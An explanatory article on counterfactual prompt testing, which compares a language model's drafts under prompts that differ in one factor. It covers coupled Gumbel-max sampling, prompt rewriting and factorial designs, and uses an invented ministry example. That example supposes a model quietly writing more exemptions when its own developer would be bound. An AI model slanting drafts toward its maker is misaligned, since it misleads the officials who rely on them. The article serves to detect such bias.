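# Counterfactual prompting: testing what drives a language model's drafts in high-stakes work

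## What a counterfactual prompt test is

Counterfactual prompting is a method for finding out what influences the text that a large language model writes. A tester changes only one thing in a request and compares the model's responses to the two versions. For example, if a clinic uses a model to summarise patients' notes, the tester can submit the same notes once with the word "male" and once with the word "female", then look for differences between the summaries. The name comes from philosophy and statistics, where a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. In the clinic example, the claim is about what the summary would have contained if the patient had been a woman.

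The *original prompt* is the request as first written, with all its documents and instructions. The *altered prompt* is the same request with one thing deliberately changed. The *target factor* is the feature whose influence the tester is testing, here the patient's sex. A *draft* is the text the model writes in answer, meant for a person to edit, sign or act on.

### From prompt to draft

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. The model, a very large formula whose numerical settings come from training on text, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token would continue the text so far, the higher its score. A short calculation turns the scores into probabilities:

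p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and has the model score the vocabulary again. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose the text so far is "The provider shall report the incident within 72 hours", and only two continuations are at all likely, a full stop and the word "unless", with made-up scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the full stop 73% of the time and "unless" 27%. The share for "unless" falls to 12% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 38% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the full stop almost every time.

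Once "unless" has been drawn, every later token has to continue from it, and the sentence will almost certainly end in an exception. Two runs of the same prompt can diverge at a single token and produce clauses with different legal effects. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the draft, and chance affects that reasoning too.

A prompt therefore leads to a range of possible drafts, some likelier than others, and each run produces one of them. The variation among drafts from repeated runs of the same prompt is *sampling noise*. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove it. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs on Trial*, a study of how models sentence criminal defendants, that identical inputs can produce varying responses even then. One cause is that computers round numbers, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from one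 run to the next. The resulting difference is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

### When the draft has consequences

This matters little for a birthday toast. The stakes are higher when people sign the text or act on it, and when they are unlikely to notice its problems.

For example, ProPublica reported in January 2026, from department records and interviews with six staffers, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its own version of Google's Gemini model to write federal transportation rules, including those that keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that "we want good enough". Staff recalled that the presenter at a December demonstration put the model's share of the writing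 at 80% to 90%. One employee got the impression that staff would be left to proofread, and another noticed that the sample document seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. Some of the talk may have been salesmanship, since two senior administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort. But a staffer briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

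Congress has a similar problem with the drafts it receives. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relays a Politico investigation into the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Congressional staffers and outside groups now draft legislation with ChatGPT and Claude, and the office has to repair it. One person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that the repairs take longer than drafting from scratch would. This is one anonymous adviser's impression, not a measurement, but its own figures make it plausible that the office is strained. It prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress, and 58% of its attorneys have less than a decade of service.

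Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the faults that the same investigation found. These can be hard to notice, since a bill that grants a tax deduction reads as smoothly as one that grants the tax credit its sponsor wanted, but a lawyer who looks up an incorrect citation will discover the error. The influence of a detail in the prompt may leave no error to discover. If a name in the briefing papers made the model likelier to add an exemption, the exemption can still be lawful, well phrased and defensible, and a proofreader with only one draft has nothing to compare it with. A counterfactual prompt test has the model write a second draft with a different name in the papers, so that the two can be compared.

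Drafts are also long and open-ended. A reporting clause has hundreds of acceptable wordings, so it can't be graded against an answer key like an exam question. Any two drafts will differ somewhere, so a tester has to decide beforehand which differences count.

Other governments and agencies are trying similar work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a US Treasury tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that New Zealand's law-drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human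 to draft them. Any checking is therefore up to the people who use the tools.

### The five steps

A counterfactual prompt test goes like this:

1. Choose the target factor. The tester picks one feature of the request and, usually, has a reason to think that it ought not to affect the draft.
2. Edit the prompt. The altered prompt should differ from the original in that feature and, so far as language permits, in nothing else.
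3. Run both prompts many times. Each run starts afresh, with no memory of the earlier ones.
4. Measure the drafts. An *outcome measure* is a rule that turns a draft into something countable, such as whether a reference letter mentions the candidate's family.
5. Compare with a baseline. The *effect* is the difference in the outcome measure's distribution between the two prompts, and the tester sets it against the difference that a mere rewording of the prompt produces.

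The second step is the core of the procedure. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe it as an edit that changes only the factor of interest. In their leading example, they swap the gendered words in short patient descriptions from a medical exam and record whether the model changes its answer. They also insist on the fifth step, because a model may react to almost any change of wording.

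Without the third step, a tester can mistake a chance difference between drafts for the influence of a feature that has none. Suppose a model writes an exemption into 30% of its drafts whatever the briefing papers contain. A tester who ran each prompt once would still find an exemption in exactly one of the two drafts in 42% of attempts (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

Choosing the target factor requires knowledge of the field more than of software. Hu and colleagues started from real Chinese court records. Their legal experts listed 65 features that should not affect sentencing, including the defendant's sex, the level of the court and whether the trial was open to the public. For each feature, they found the relevant passage in the record, replaced the fact with an alternative, and sent the model a separate query for every version. They mainly measured the length of the prison term in months. They also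 discarded some combinations of feature and crime in which the feature might be legally relevant, because the test would otherwise count correct legal reasoning as bias. For example, a defendant's occupation usually should not affect the sentence, but the law may make it relevant in a bribery case.

Both studies measure a decision, a diagnosis or a number of months, which a program can read directly. In a drafting task, the decision is somewhere in several pages of prose or implied by an omission, so the fourth step takes much more work.

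### The economists' version

Economists ran this kind of test on employers long before anyone ran it on language models. In a correspondence study, researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications that match in everything relevant but carry different names. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each CV a name common among either white or Black Americans, and measured whether the employer called or wrote back.

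The employer corresponds to the model, the application to the prompt, and the name to the target factor. Because the researchers assign the names at random, the applicants' schooling or experience cannot explain a difference in callback rates between the two groups of names.

A model is in some ways easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so the economists have to compare responses across many employers and many slightly different CVs. With a model, the tester can submit the same request a thousand times, change the name, and submit it a thousand times more. Each run begins from the same starting point, and no recruiter spends time on fictitious applicants. But a model's responses can be harder to compare. The economists only have to record whether a callback came, while the tester may have to decide whether two letters of several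 pages each amount to the same answer.

### Two other uses of the name

"Counterfactual prompting" can also mean asking a model to reason about a hypothetical stated in the prompt, such as what would follow if the defendant had been a minor or if the drug had not been on the market. In a counterfactual prompt test, the model receives one version of the facts, presented as true, with no hint that another version exists. The tester compares the responses to the different versions afterwards. The literature does not clearly separate the two uses. Hu and colleagues introduce counterfactual prompting as a technique that encourages models to reason with alternative facts, but then use separate queries to run a swap test. Readers therefore have to check what the researchers did to know which meaning applies.

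The other use is generating training data. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite labelled examples so that the correct label changed. They then trained smaller models on both the originals and the rewrites. In their example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable may learn to treat the name "Nolan" as praise if it appears mostly in favourable reviews. The remedy is to add reviews that keep the name but reverse the verdict, such as "Nolan's films always disappoint me."

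Data augmentation changes the meaning of a text while holding the irrelevant word fixed, to build a better classifier. A swap test does nearly the opposite. The tester changes a word that should be irrelevant and keeps the meaning the same, to learn how an existing model behaves without training it.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and so are the ministry, the memo and the firms in it.

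A ministry wants a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents with their systems. An official asks a language model to draft the reporting clause and attaches a background memo. One sentence of the memo names the company that the new requirement will affect most, which is the model's developer in the original prompt and a rival in the altered one. The instruction, the rest of the memo and the model's settings stay the same.

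The target factor is thus the identity of the firm that the rule would bind. A tester might suspect that a model goes easier on its own developer, perhaps because of something in its training. The model might also be harsher on its developer, or treat it like any other firm. The official has no reason to want the firm's identity to affect the draft. The memo names the firm so that the drafter understands the market, and the ministry would expect the same clause whichever company was the largest.

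The outcome measure is whether the draft contains an exemption, meaning any wording that frees some company or some class of incident from the duty to report. Exemptions are common in statutes, so a busy reader may overlook one, even though it can determine whether the law applies to the firm at all. The tester runs the original and altered prompts a few hundred times each and counts the drafts from each prompt that contain an exemption. For the baseline, the tester also runs versions of the original memo that still name the developer but reword the surrounding sentences.

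## The causal question a comparison answers

Suppose the tester has run both versions of the ministry's memo, and exemptions appear in 45% of the drafts when the memo names the model's developer and in 30% when it names the rival. Percentages from a few hundred runs would have a margin of error, but for now we can treat these two as exact. The difference between them shows how much the firm's name changes the chance of an exemption. An official with one finished draft that contains an exemption may want to know whether that draft would have lacked it if the memo had named the rival, but the two percentages are not enough to determine that.

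### The average effect

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered prompt and Y is the draft. The model assigns every possible draft a probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. P(Y|x) is the resulting distribution over drafts under the original prompt, and P(Y|x′) is the distribution under the altered one.

Even a short clause has far too many possible wordings for anyone to estimate P(Y|x) draft by draft. The outcome measure solves this by sorting the drafts into a few groups. Let m(Y) be 1 if a draft contains an exemption and 0 if it doesn't. The effect is then

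effect = E[m(Y) | x′] − E[m(Y) | x] = 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15

where E means the average over all the drafts that the model might write. Naming the rival instead of the developer lowers the exemption rate by 15 percentage points. For a yes-or-no measure, the average contains everything there is to compare. A tester who counted exemptions per draft would have to look further, because a prompt that always produces one exemption has the same average as a prompt that produces none half the time and two the other half.

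The comparison is a true experiment because the tester decides which name goes into each prompt and keeps everything else the same. If the ministry instead searched its archive for AI-written clauses and compared those whose memos named the developer with those whose memos named the rival, a difference in exemptions could come from something other than the name, such as which officials wrote the requests or which papers were attached.

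The comparison still assumes that the model and its settings stay the same throughout. A tester who runs all the original prompts in March and all the altered ones in April could mistake the effect of a software update for the effect of the edit, so it is safer to alternate them. One run must not influence another, which holds if each starts afresh. The edit must also change only the target factor. Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt can express a factor such as a patient's sex in many wordings, and that the factor's effect is well defined only if all the wordings lead to the same outcome. The 15-point effect is for this memo, and a claim about the ministry's drafting in general would need an average over many memos.

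### Would this very draft have been different?

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of drafts, each pair consists of a draft the model wrote about its developer and the draft it would have written about the rival on the same occasion. An exemption appears in 45 of the drafts about the developer and 30 of the drafts about the rival.

The 30 could all be partners of the 45, in which case 15 of the 45 exemptions, or one in three, would have disappeared with the change of name. It is also possible that none of the 30 is a partner of the 45. Then all 45 exemptions would have disappeared, and 30 other drafts would have gained one. Both patterns fit the measured rates, so the official can infer only that the exemption in a draft like this one had at least a one-in-three chance of disappearing.

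The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different). Despite its name, a counterfactual prompt test mostly answers questions about intervention. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress that an intervention produces new texts unconnected to any earlier one, whereas a counterfactual is about a text that already exists.

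More runs would not help the official. As Ravfogel and colleagues explain, two causal descriptions of a system can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about individual cases. A language model may give "unless" a 27% probability of coming next, but that probability doesn't determine how the software turns a random number into a choice, and the answer for an individual case depends on how it does so. At a temperature of zero, the difficulty would disappear, at least in theory, because each prompt would have only one possible draft.

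### Coupled sampling and the Gumbel-max trick

One way to get an individual answer is to specify how chance enters and hold it fixed. In *coupled sampling*, the tester runs two prompts with the same random numbers, so that chance differs less between them. The usual tool is the Gumbel-max trick, which chooses a token like this:

1. Take the model's score for every token in the vocabulary. The logarithm of each token's probability will do.
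2. Draw a separate random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood in a year. A computer can make one by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln u).
3. Add each token's random number to its score and pick the token with the highest total.
4. For the other prompt, compute new scores but keep the random numbers.

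The first three steps are another way of drawing a token. They provably select each token with exactly its probability, so the drafts from either prompt, taken alone, have the same distribution as before. The fourth step only links the two runs.

Suppose a model has to choose between "the provider shall report" and "the provider may report". It gives "shall" a probability of 0.6 and "may" 0.4 under the original prompt, and 0.5 each under the altered prompt. The random numbers are 0.20 for "shall" and 0.50 for "may" under both prompts, and each is added to the natural log of the word's probability. Under the original prompt, the totals are −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 for "shall" and −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 for "may", so the model writes "shall", which has the higher total. Under the altered prompt, they are −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 for "shall" and −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 for "may", so it writes "may".

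For this to happen, the random number for "may" has to exceed the one for "shall" by between 0 and 0.405, which is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. That is the case in one draw out of ten. In 100 pairs of runs, the expected counts are:

| Original prompt | Altered prompt | Independent draws | Coupled draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | shall | 30 | 50 |
| shall | may | 30 | 10 |
| may | shall | 20 | 0 |
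| may | may | 20 | 40 |

Independent draws differ half the time, and coupled draws one time in ten. In both columns, "shall" appears 60 times under the original prompt and 50 times under the altered one, an average effect of 10 points. With independent draws, that effect is the net of 30 changes away from "shall" and 20 toward it, while with coupled draws all 10 changes are away from it.

Coupling makes the effect easier to measure. A tester can score each draft 1 if it uses "shall" and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the altered prompt's score from the original's. The variance of that difference is 0.49 for independent draws and 0.09 for coupled ones, so the tester needs fewer than a fifth as many coupled pairs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove that, in general, the independent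 variance equals the coupled variance plus twice the covariance of the two outcomes under shared random numbers. Coupling therefore helps whenever the same random numbers tend to push both outcomes in the same direction. They also observe that in a two-word case, if the model's probabilities are available, a tester can subtract them instead of sampling. Sampling is useful for longer texts.

The trick also favours the token chosen the first time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that chose "A" over "B" when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. If a change in the text moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the coupled run must choose "A" again, because "A" has become more likely relative to "B". Under this property, called *counterfactual stability*, another token can replace the original only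 if its probability has risen relative to the original token's.

### What the experiments found

Chatzi and colleagues tried coupled sampling on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original random numbers, it repeated the whole second sentence and the start of the third before diverging. Lyra ends up alone after finding treasure that fades as she touches it, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love.

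The name Maeve shifted the probabilities enough to change one word, and the happy ending may be due more to what happened to follow that word. The story is therefore not enough to conclude that the name causes happy endings. Other small edits had very different effects. Deleting the adjective "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of the story.

They then tested similarity on a larger scale, with 2,000 questions from real chatbot users. For each answer, they made two altered versions, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half. In each of these 4,000 versions, they regenerated everything after the replacement. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the new continuation into the old one, relative to length. Coupled continuations stayed closer to the original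 than independent ones in both models.

Their third experiment resembles a bias test. They had each model invent census records, 114 usable ones from Llama and 158 from Ministral, then changed a person's sex or race and had the model regenerate the later fields with the same random numbers. With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to "female", and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to "male". The original records didn't show this, because the median income was the same for both sexes. The pattern emerged mainly because the records were edited. Comparing the original men with the original women is like searching the ministry's archive, since neither changes a record. Rerunning each altered record with fresh random numbers would have estimated the same average changes, only less precisely.

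Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much precision shared random numbers add, comparing models rather than prompts. They put multiple-choice questions to several models ten times each, with and without shared random numbers. Sharing the numbers reduced the samples needed by 40% when they estimated the difference in accuracy between Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters, to within about 3.4 percentage points, on college computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for models that were more alike, and there was almost none for very different models. The mathematics depends only on the two sets of token probabilities, so it should also apply to two prompts for one model. A one-word edit to a long memo looks like a favourable case, though the reduction could be smaller for drafting than for exam questions answered with a single letter.

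They also found that when a judge picks the better output in each pair, the share of wins depends on how the outputs are paired. In the shall/may case, a judge who prefers the stricter clause would pick the original prompt's clause in 30% of independent pairs but only 10% of coupled ones. The gap between wins and losses is the same either way when there are two prompts, but with three or more, the ranking can change. In their experiment, GPT-4o judged six models' answers to 500 questions. The full Llama 8B model tied for first with a compressed version of itself under independent sampling, but came first alone under coupled sampling. A tester who wants to rank several firms' names by how lenient their drafts are should therefore count the exemptions in each set of drafts, which gives the same expected ranking however the drafts are paired.

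### Working backwards from a finished draft

The method described so far requires the software to record its random numbers, or the state of the generator that made them, during the first run. The official's draft probably came without such a record. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer random numbers that could have led to the text. At each position, they draw a plausible winning total for the token that appears there, then a lower total for every other token. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals leaves random numbers that would have produced exactly this text, and they reuse these for the counterfactual run.

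Many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text, so the answer is a probability. If the model wrote "shall" when that word had a probability of 0.6, the table's coupled column shows that it would still have written "shall" under the altered prompt in 50 of 60 cases, or 83%.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model itself. In one test, they used a technique that edits a single fact in a model's parameters to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They had the original model write 500 sentences, each continuing the first five words of a randomly chosen Wikipedia sentence, then generated the versions the edited model would have written. The sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, so an edit that changed only its location would have left them unchanged. The typical edit distance between the two versions was 10–15%, and this was the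 most precise technique they tried. For 75 other sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome and 45.4% still had it in Paris.

Chatzi and colleagues edited the model's output, and the other two groups modified or replaced the model. None of these experiments changed a user's document and then examined a long professional draft.

### After the two texts diverge

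Each set of random numbers is tied to a position in the text, so the set for position 40 helps choose the fortieth token, whatever the sentence says by then. Suppose the original draft reads "shall report the incident within 72 hours" and the altered one reads "shall promptly report the incident within 72 hours". After "promptly", each word in the altered draft comes one position later than in the original. The random numbers that helped choose "72" in the original now help choose "within", a choice to which they have no meaningful relation.

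The scores change too, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the drift in their sentences, which had at most 25 new tokens, to small differences in word choice that build up quickly. A draft law has thousands of tokens, so if the memo's edit changes a word in the first paragraph, an exemption on page three may be almost as random as in an independent run. If a model reasons in writing before it drafts, the two runs can diverge before the draft begins.

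None of this changes the average effect, since each prompt still produces its drafts at the right rates. But it reduces the gain in precision and weakens any claim about what would have happened to this exemption.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the whole apparatus answers a question that is simpler than it looks. A language model is meant to be a device with real chances in it, and a causal description should treat those chances as basic instead of replacing them with a fixed mechanism and hidden random numbers. To find out what the model might have written about the rival, one runs the altered prompt. In symbols, with asterisks for the counterfactual case:

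P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x′) = P(Y = y* | X = x′)

The original draft y appears on the left-hand side but not on the right, so knowing what the model wrote does not help predict what it would have written under a different prompt. Beckers derives this from a general rule about chance, that an observed outcome is evidence only of how a mechanism behaved with the inputs it actually had. Every token in a draft has the whole prompt among its inputs. Changing the prompt therefore changes the inputs to every token, and the original draft provides no information about how the model would have responded to them.

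For the official, the answer is then 70%, because 70% of drafts about the rival lack an exemption. In the single-word example, the chance that "shall" would have stayed is 50%, compared with 83% with the Gumbel-max trick.

Beckers makes two arguments against the coupled approach. The first concerns the random numbers, which computers generate by formula from a starting value that might be the current time. Taken literally, the question of what the model would have written under another prompt could then have one answer for Tuesday and another for Wednesday, although nobody who asks it cares about the day. Chatzi and Ravfogel avoid this problem by substituting a sampler they chose, but then their answers describe that sampler.

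His second argument is that the choice is partly arbitrary, because many samplers have counterfactual stability and still give different individual answers. In Beckers's example, three possible outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the original prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the altered one. Given that the model produced the second output, which is impossible under the altered prompt, the Gumbel-max trick puts the other two at 0.35 and 0.65. The observation doesn't justify that shift from 0.4 and 0.6. He sees stability as a preference for counterfactuals that resemble the original, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others, such as finding a small edit that changes the draft a lot. He also shows how to add such a preference explicitly, by restricting which outputs count. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of generating alternative versions of student writing,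 in effect treats the random numbers as he describes, as an adjustable control on how closely a new text follows a reference.

The argument about arbitrariness is strong. Chatzi and colleagues themselves tried a second standard sampler, which arranges the tokens along a line in a fixed order and picks a point on it with a single random number. The texts were less similar than with the Gumbel-max trick, even though the model and probabilities were the same. An official who asks about a particular draft should not get an answer that depends on which sampler a programmer happened to install.

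But the simple rule has an odd consequence too. Suppose the tester adds a stray space to the memo, and every probability stays exactly the same. Under Beckers's rule, a draft with an exemption would still have had a 55% chance of lacking one, because any change to the prompt means a fresh draw. With coupled sampling the draft would stay the same, which is closer to what people usually mean by a detail making no difference. Beckers can reply that nothing fixes how a chance event would have turned out under a different prompt. Even so, the 70% is not the chance that the name was to blame. It should be compared with the 55% of drafts that lack an exemption when the memo still names the developer. The difference, 15 points, is again the average effect.

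The disagreement therefore has little bearing on the test itself. Both sides accept the 15-point difference, and coupled sampling is a legitimate way to measure it with fewer runs. But without a further assumption about the sampler, coupled sampling can't show that this particular draft contains the exemption because the memo named the developer.

### What each approach requires

Anyone with an ordinary account can estimate the average effect by running each prompt many times. Beckers regards this as the main practical advantage of his view. He notes that estimating a distribution by repeated runs is not feasible when there are too many possible outputs, but is feasible when there are only a few. Repeated runs are therefore feasible for draft laws if the outcome measure is yes or no, because each draft then has only two possible results.

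For coupled sampling, the tester has to control how the software picks tokens. With an open model, this takes almost no extra work. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that an efficient implementation only has to start both runs from the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. A shared seed isn't enough when a run restarts partway through a text, as with Captain Maeve, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the generator at every token. An outside tester usually can't do this with a commercial model, because the method needs the probabilities of the next token at each step. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that providers could use the method in their internal evaluations.

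Working backwards from a finished draft is the most demanding approach. The tester needs the same model, the complete original prompt, the settings, and the scores for the entire vocabulary at every position in the text. A ministry that wants to be able to investigate a particular clause later would have to keep all of that or run the model itself.

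## Writing the altered prompt, and what else the edit changes

The 15-point difference in exemptions came from replacing the name of the model's developer with a rival's. The difference may be due to who made the model, but the rival may also be smaller, less well known or based in another country, and any of these could affect how a model writes a reporting clause. The tester can rule out more or fewer of these explanations depending on the edit.

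### Replacing, adding and removing words

The simplest edit replaces a word or a name. A program can do it across thousands of documents, and anyone can see exactly what changed, but it is easy to do badly. Changing a patient from male to female requires new pronouns, a new title and perhaps a new first name, and "his wife" has to become "her wife" or "her husband". "Her wife" changes the patient's apparent sexual orientation and "her husband" changes the spouse's sex, so either way the edit changes more than the patient's sex.

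Names are harder still, because a first name can suggest a person's age, class or religion as well as their race. Experiments that use names to signal race must assume that people respond only to the race. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, call this the excludability assumption. They tested it with public records and an audit that used many aliases. As their title suggests, they defend using names this way. Using many names matters because a tester with one name per group can't distinguish the effect of race from the effect of that particular name.

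Adding a sentence lets the tester introduce a fact that the original prompt doesn't mention. It also makes the prompt longer and suggests that the fact is relevant, since people usually leave irrelevant details out of briefing memos. Suppose exemptions become rarer after the tester adds "The firm is based in Canada." The model may be responding to Canada, or to the hint that the ministry cares where firms are based. Comparing two added sentences that name different countries removes the second explanation. To see how much an addition by itself changes the draft, Yang and colleagues put a fixed, unrelated sentence at the start of the prompt.

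Removing a cue shows how the reader responds without that information. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2022) mentions a field trial in which researchers masked the stated race in police reports that prosecutors then used to make real charging decisions. Other details, such as a name or a street, may still reveal what was removed. A model can also replace the missing detail with a default assumption. If the memo mentions only "a leading AI company", the model may assume a famous American one, so a test meant to compare a named firm with an unnamed one would instead compare two firms.

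### Rewriting a whole document

Some factors, such as tone, can't be changed by swapping a single word. To find out whether a worried tone in the memo leads to more exemptions, the tester has to rewrite the memo, probably with a language model.

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, applied this to the speeches executives give when they present annual results, which average about 3,000 words. A language model rewrote speeches along six dimensions, including optimism and uncertainty, while keeping the figures the same. A separate statistical model then predicted financial analysts' earnings forecasts from each version. More optimistic versions raised the predicted forecast by an average of 0.35 percentage points, with earnings expressed as a share of the stock price. No analyst read the rewritten speeches, so this figure measures a change in the statistical model's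 predictions. It measures the effect of optimism alone only if the rewriting changed nothing else.

Rewriting often changes more than intended. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of film reviews that GPT-4o rewrote from negative to positive. One reviewer had joked that the cast's acting teachers ought to interrupt the film and apologise. In the rewrite, the reviewer is amazed at the unique performances the teachers crafted. The opinion flipped as intended, but the joke is gone and the teachers now get the credit. Another reviewer had kindly given a terrible film a 2 instead of a 1. The rewrite calls it the best film but keeps the 2.

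The instruction to the rewriter also affects what the tester measures. Reber and colleagues point out that a request to make a text "more helpful" is more precise if it adds that the text should provide relevant information or clarification. The tester then measures the effect of something closer to added information than to helpfulness in general.

### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o also tends to correct typos when asked to change something else. This was a problem for Reber and colleagues, who wanted to know how features of a text affect its score from a reward model, which rates responses during a language model's training. If they compared an original containing typos with a corrected rewrite, the difference in score would include the effect of the typos.

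Their solution is to have the rewriter change the text and then change it back. They compare the two rewritten versions and leave the original out of the comparison. For a ministry memo with a neutral tone, the procedure would go like this:

1. Have a model rewrite the memo x so that it sounds worried about the cost to industry. Call the result Re(x, 1).
2. Have the same model rewrite that version in a neutral tone. Call the result Re(Re(x, 1), 0).
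3. Run both rewritten memos many times and compare the drafts.

In the notation for the average effect, the estimate is

effect = E[m(Y) | Re(x, 1)] − E[m(Y) | Re(Re(x, 1), 0)]

Both memos now have the rewriter's spelling, formatting and favourite phrases, so the influence of these should cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", and the second began with "It" again. Neither rewrite had typos, and both scored −5.6. If we compare the original with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points, but there is no difference between the two rewrites. Across the whole set, the error from rewriting once grew as the researchers added more typos, while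 the estimate from rewriting twice stayed near zero.

The second rewrite made less difference in another experiment, which tested whether a review's length affects a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Rewriting once already put the effect near zero, although the estimate drifted as the researchers strengthened the correlation between length and opinion. The extra step is cheap in any case, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

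The cancellation works only if the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption fails if the model lengthens a memo when making it sound worried and shortens it when making it neutral, or if it makes the text a little blander with every pass. The side changes must also shift the outcome by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. That is doubtful for exemption rates near 0% or 100%, since a change that adds ten points to a rate of 45% can't add ten points to a rate of 97%.

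The effect of an edit can also depend on the starting documents. Reber and colleagues estimate it separately for texts that originally had the feature and texts that originally lacked it, and the two estimates can differ substantially. For example, making a calm memo worried may change the drafts more than calming a worried one.

### Changing several factors at once

A factorial design varies two or more factors and tests every combination. It can reveal an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Suppose the tester varies the firm's name and also whether the memo contains a sentence about the cost of compliance. With made-up exemption rates, the results might be:

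| | Developer named | Rival named | Effect of naming the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence about costs | 45% | 30% | −15 points |
| Sentence about costs | 70% | 40% | −30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (40 − 70) − (30 − 45) = −30 − (−15) = −15 points

The sentence about costs adds 25 points when the memo names the developer but only 10 when it names the rival. In this example, the model gives cost more weight as a reason for an exemption when its own developer would benefit. Changing the name has an effect of −15 points in the memo without the sentence and −30 points in the memo with it, so the average of −22.5 is not accurate for either memo. A tester who changed the name only in the memo without the sentence would find half the effect it has in the other memo.

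Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of the name in one row takes about four times as many runs in total. With 400 runs of each of the four prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points for the effect of the name in either row, but about 9.3 points for the interaction. The number of prompts also doubles with every two-valued factor, so six factors produce 64 prompts. Full factorial designs are therefore best reserved for a few factors that the tester has reason to think interact.

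### Checking the edit

After a word swap, a program can split both prompts into sentences, match them up and list the pairs that differ. Every sentence outside the intended edit should be identical. After a complete rewrite, hardly any sentence will be identical, so the comparison has to focus on details that must not change, such as numbers, dates, names and legal terms. For example, if a memo said firms "must" report incidents and the rewrite says they "should", the rewrite has changed the request.

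The altered prompt also has to make sense. A tester can't turn a pregnant patient into a man, so has to drop such records from the test. The tester should also drop the review that praises a film but rates it 2, because a model may respond to the contradiction instead of the opinion. In the ministry's memo, the sentence about the firm the law will affect most would be hard to believe if it named an unknown start-up. But dropping cases narrows the claim the tester can make. A test of how the patient's sex affects the drafts provides no evidence about pregnancy or prostate cancer records if it leaves them all out, and those may be the records where a difference in the drafts matters most.

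A second language model can check edits in bulk. The tester gives it both versions without saying which is the original, and asks it to list every fact that differs and anything that sounds unnatural. The model can also score both versions. Matera had a language model rate each speech from 0 to 10 on each of the six dimensions, and rating a text this way before and after a rewrite would show whether jargon had increased along with optimism. The checking model may miss the same things as the rewriting model, particularly if one company built both, so a person should still read a sample.

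Another check is to rewrite the text twice, first changing the target factor and then changing it back. If the rewriter changed nothing else, the scores should return to where they started. When Reber and colleagues tried this on a set of chatbot responses, the scores shifted, so the rewriter must have changed something else, though the check doesn't identify what. Reber and colleagues also concede that judging whether a counterfactual text is good is ultimately subjective.

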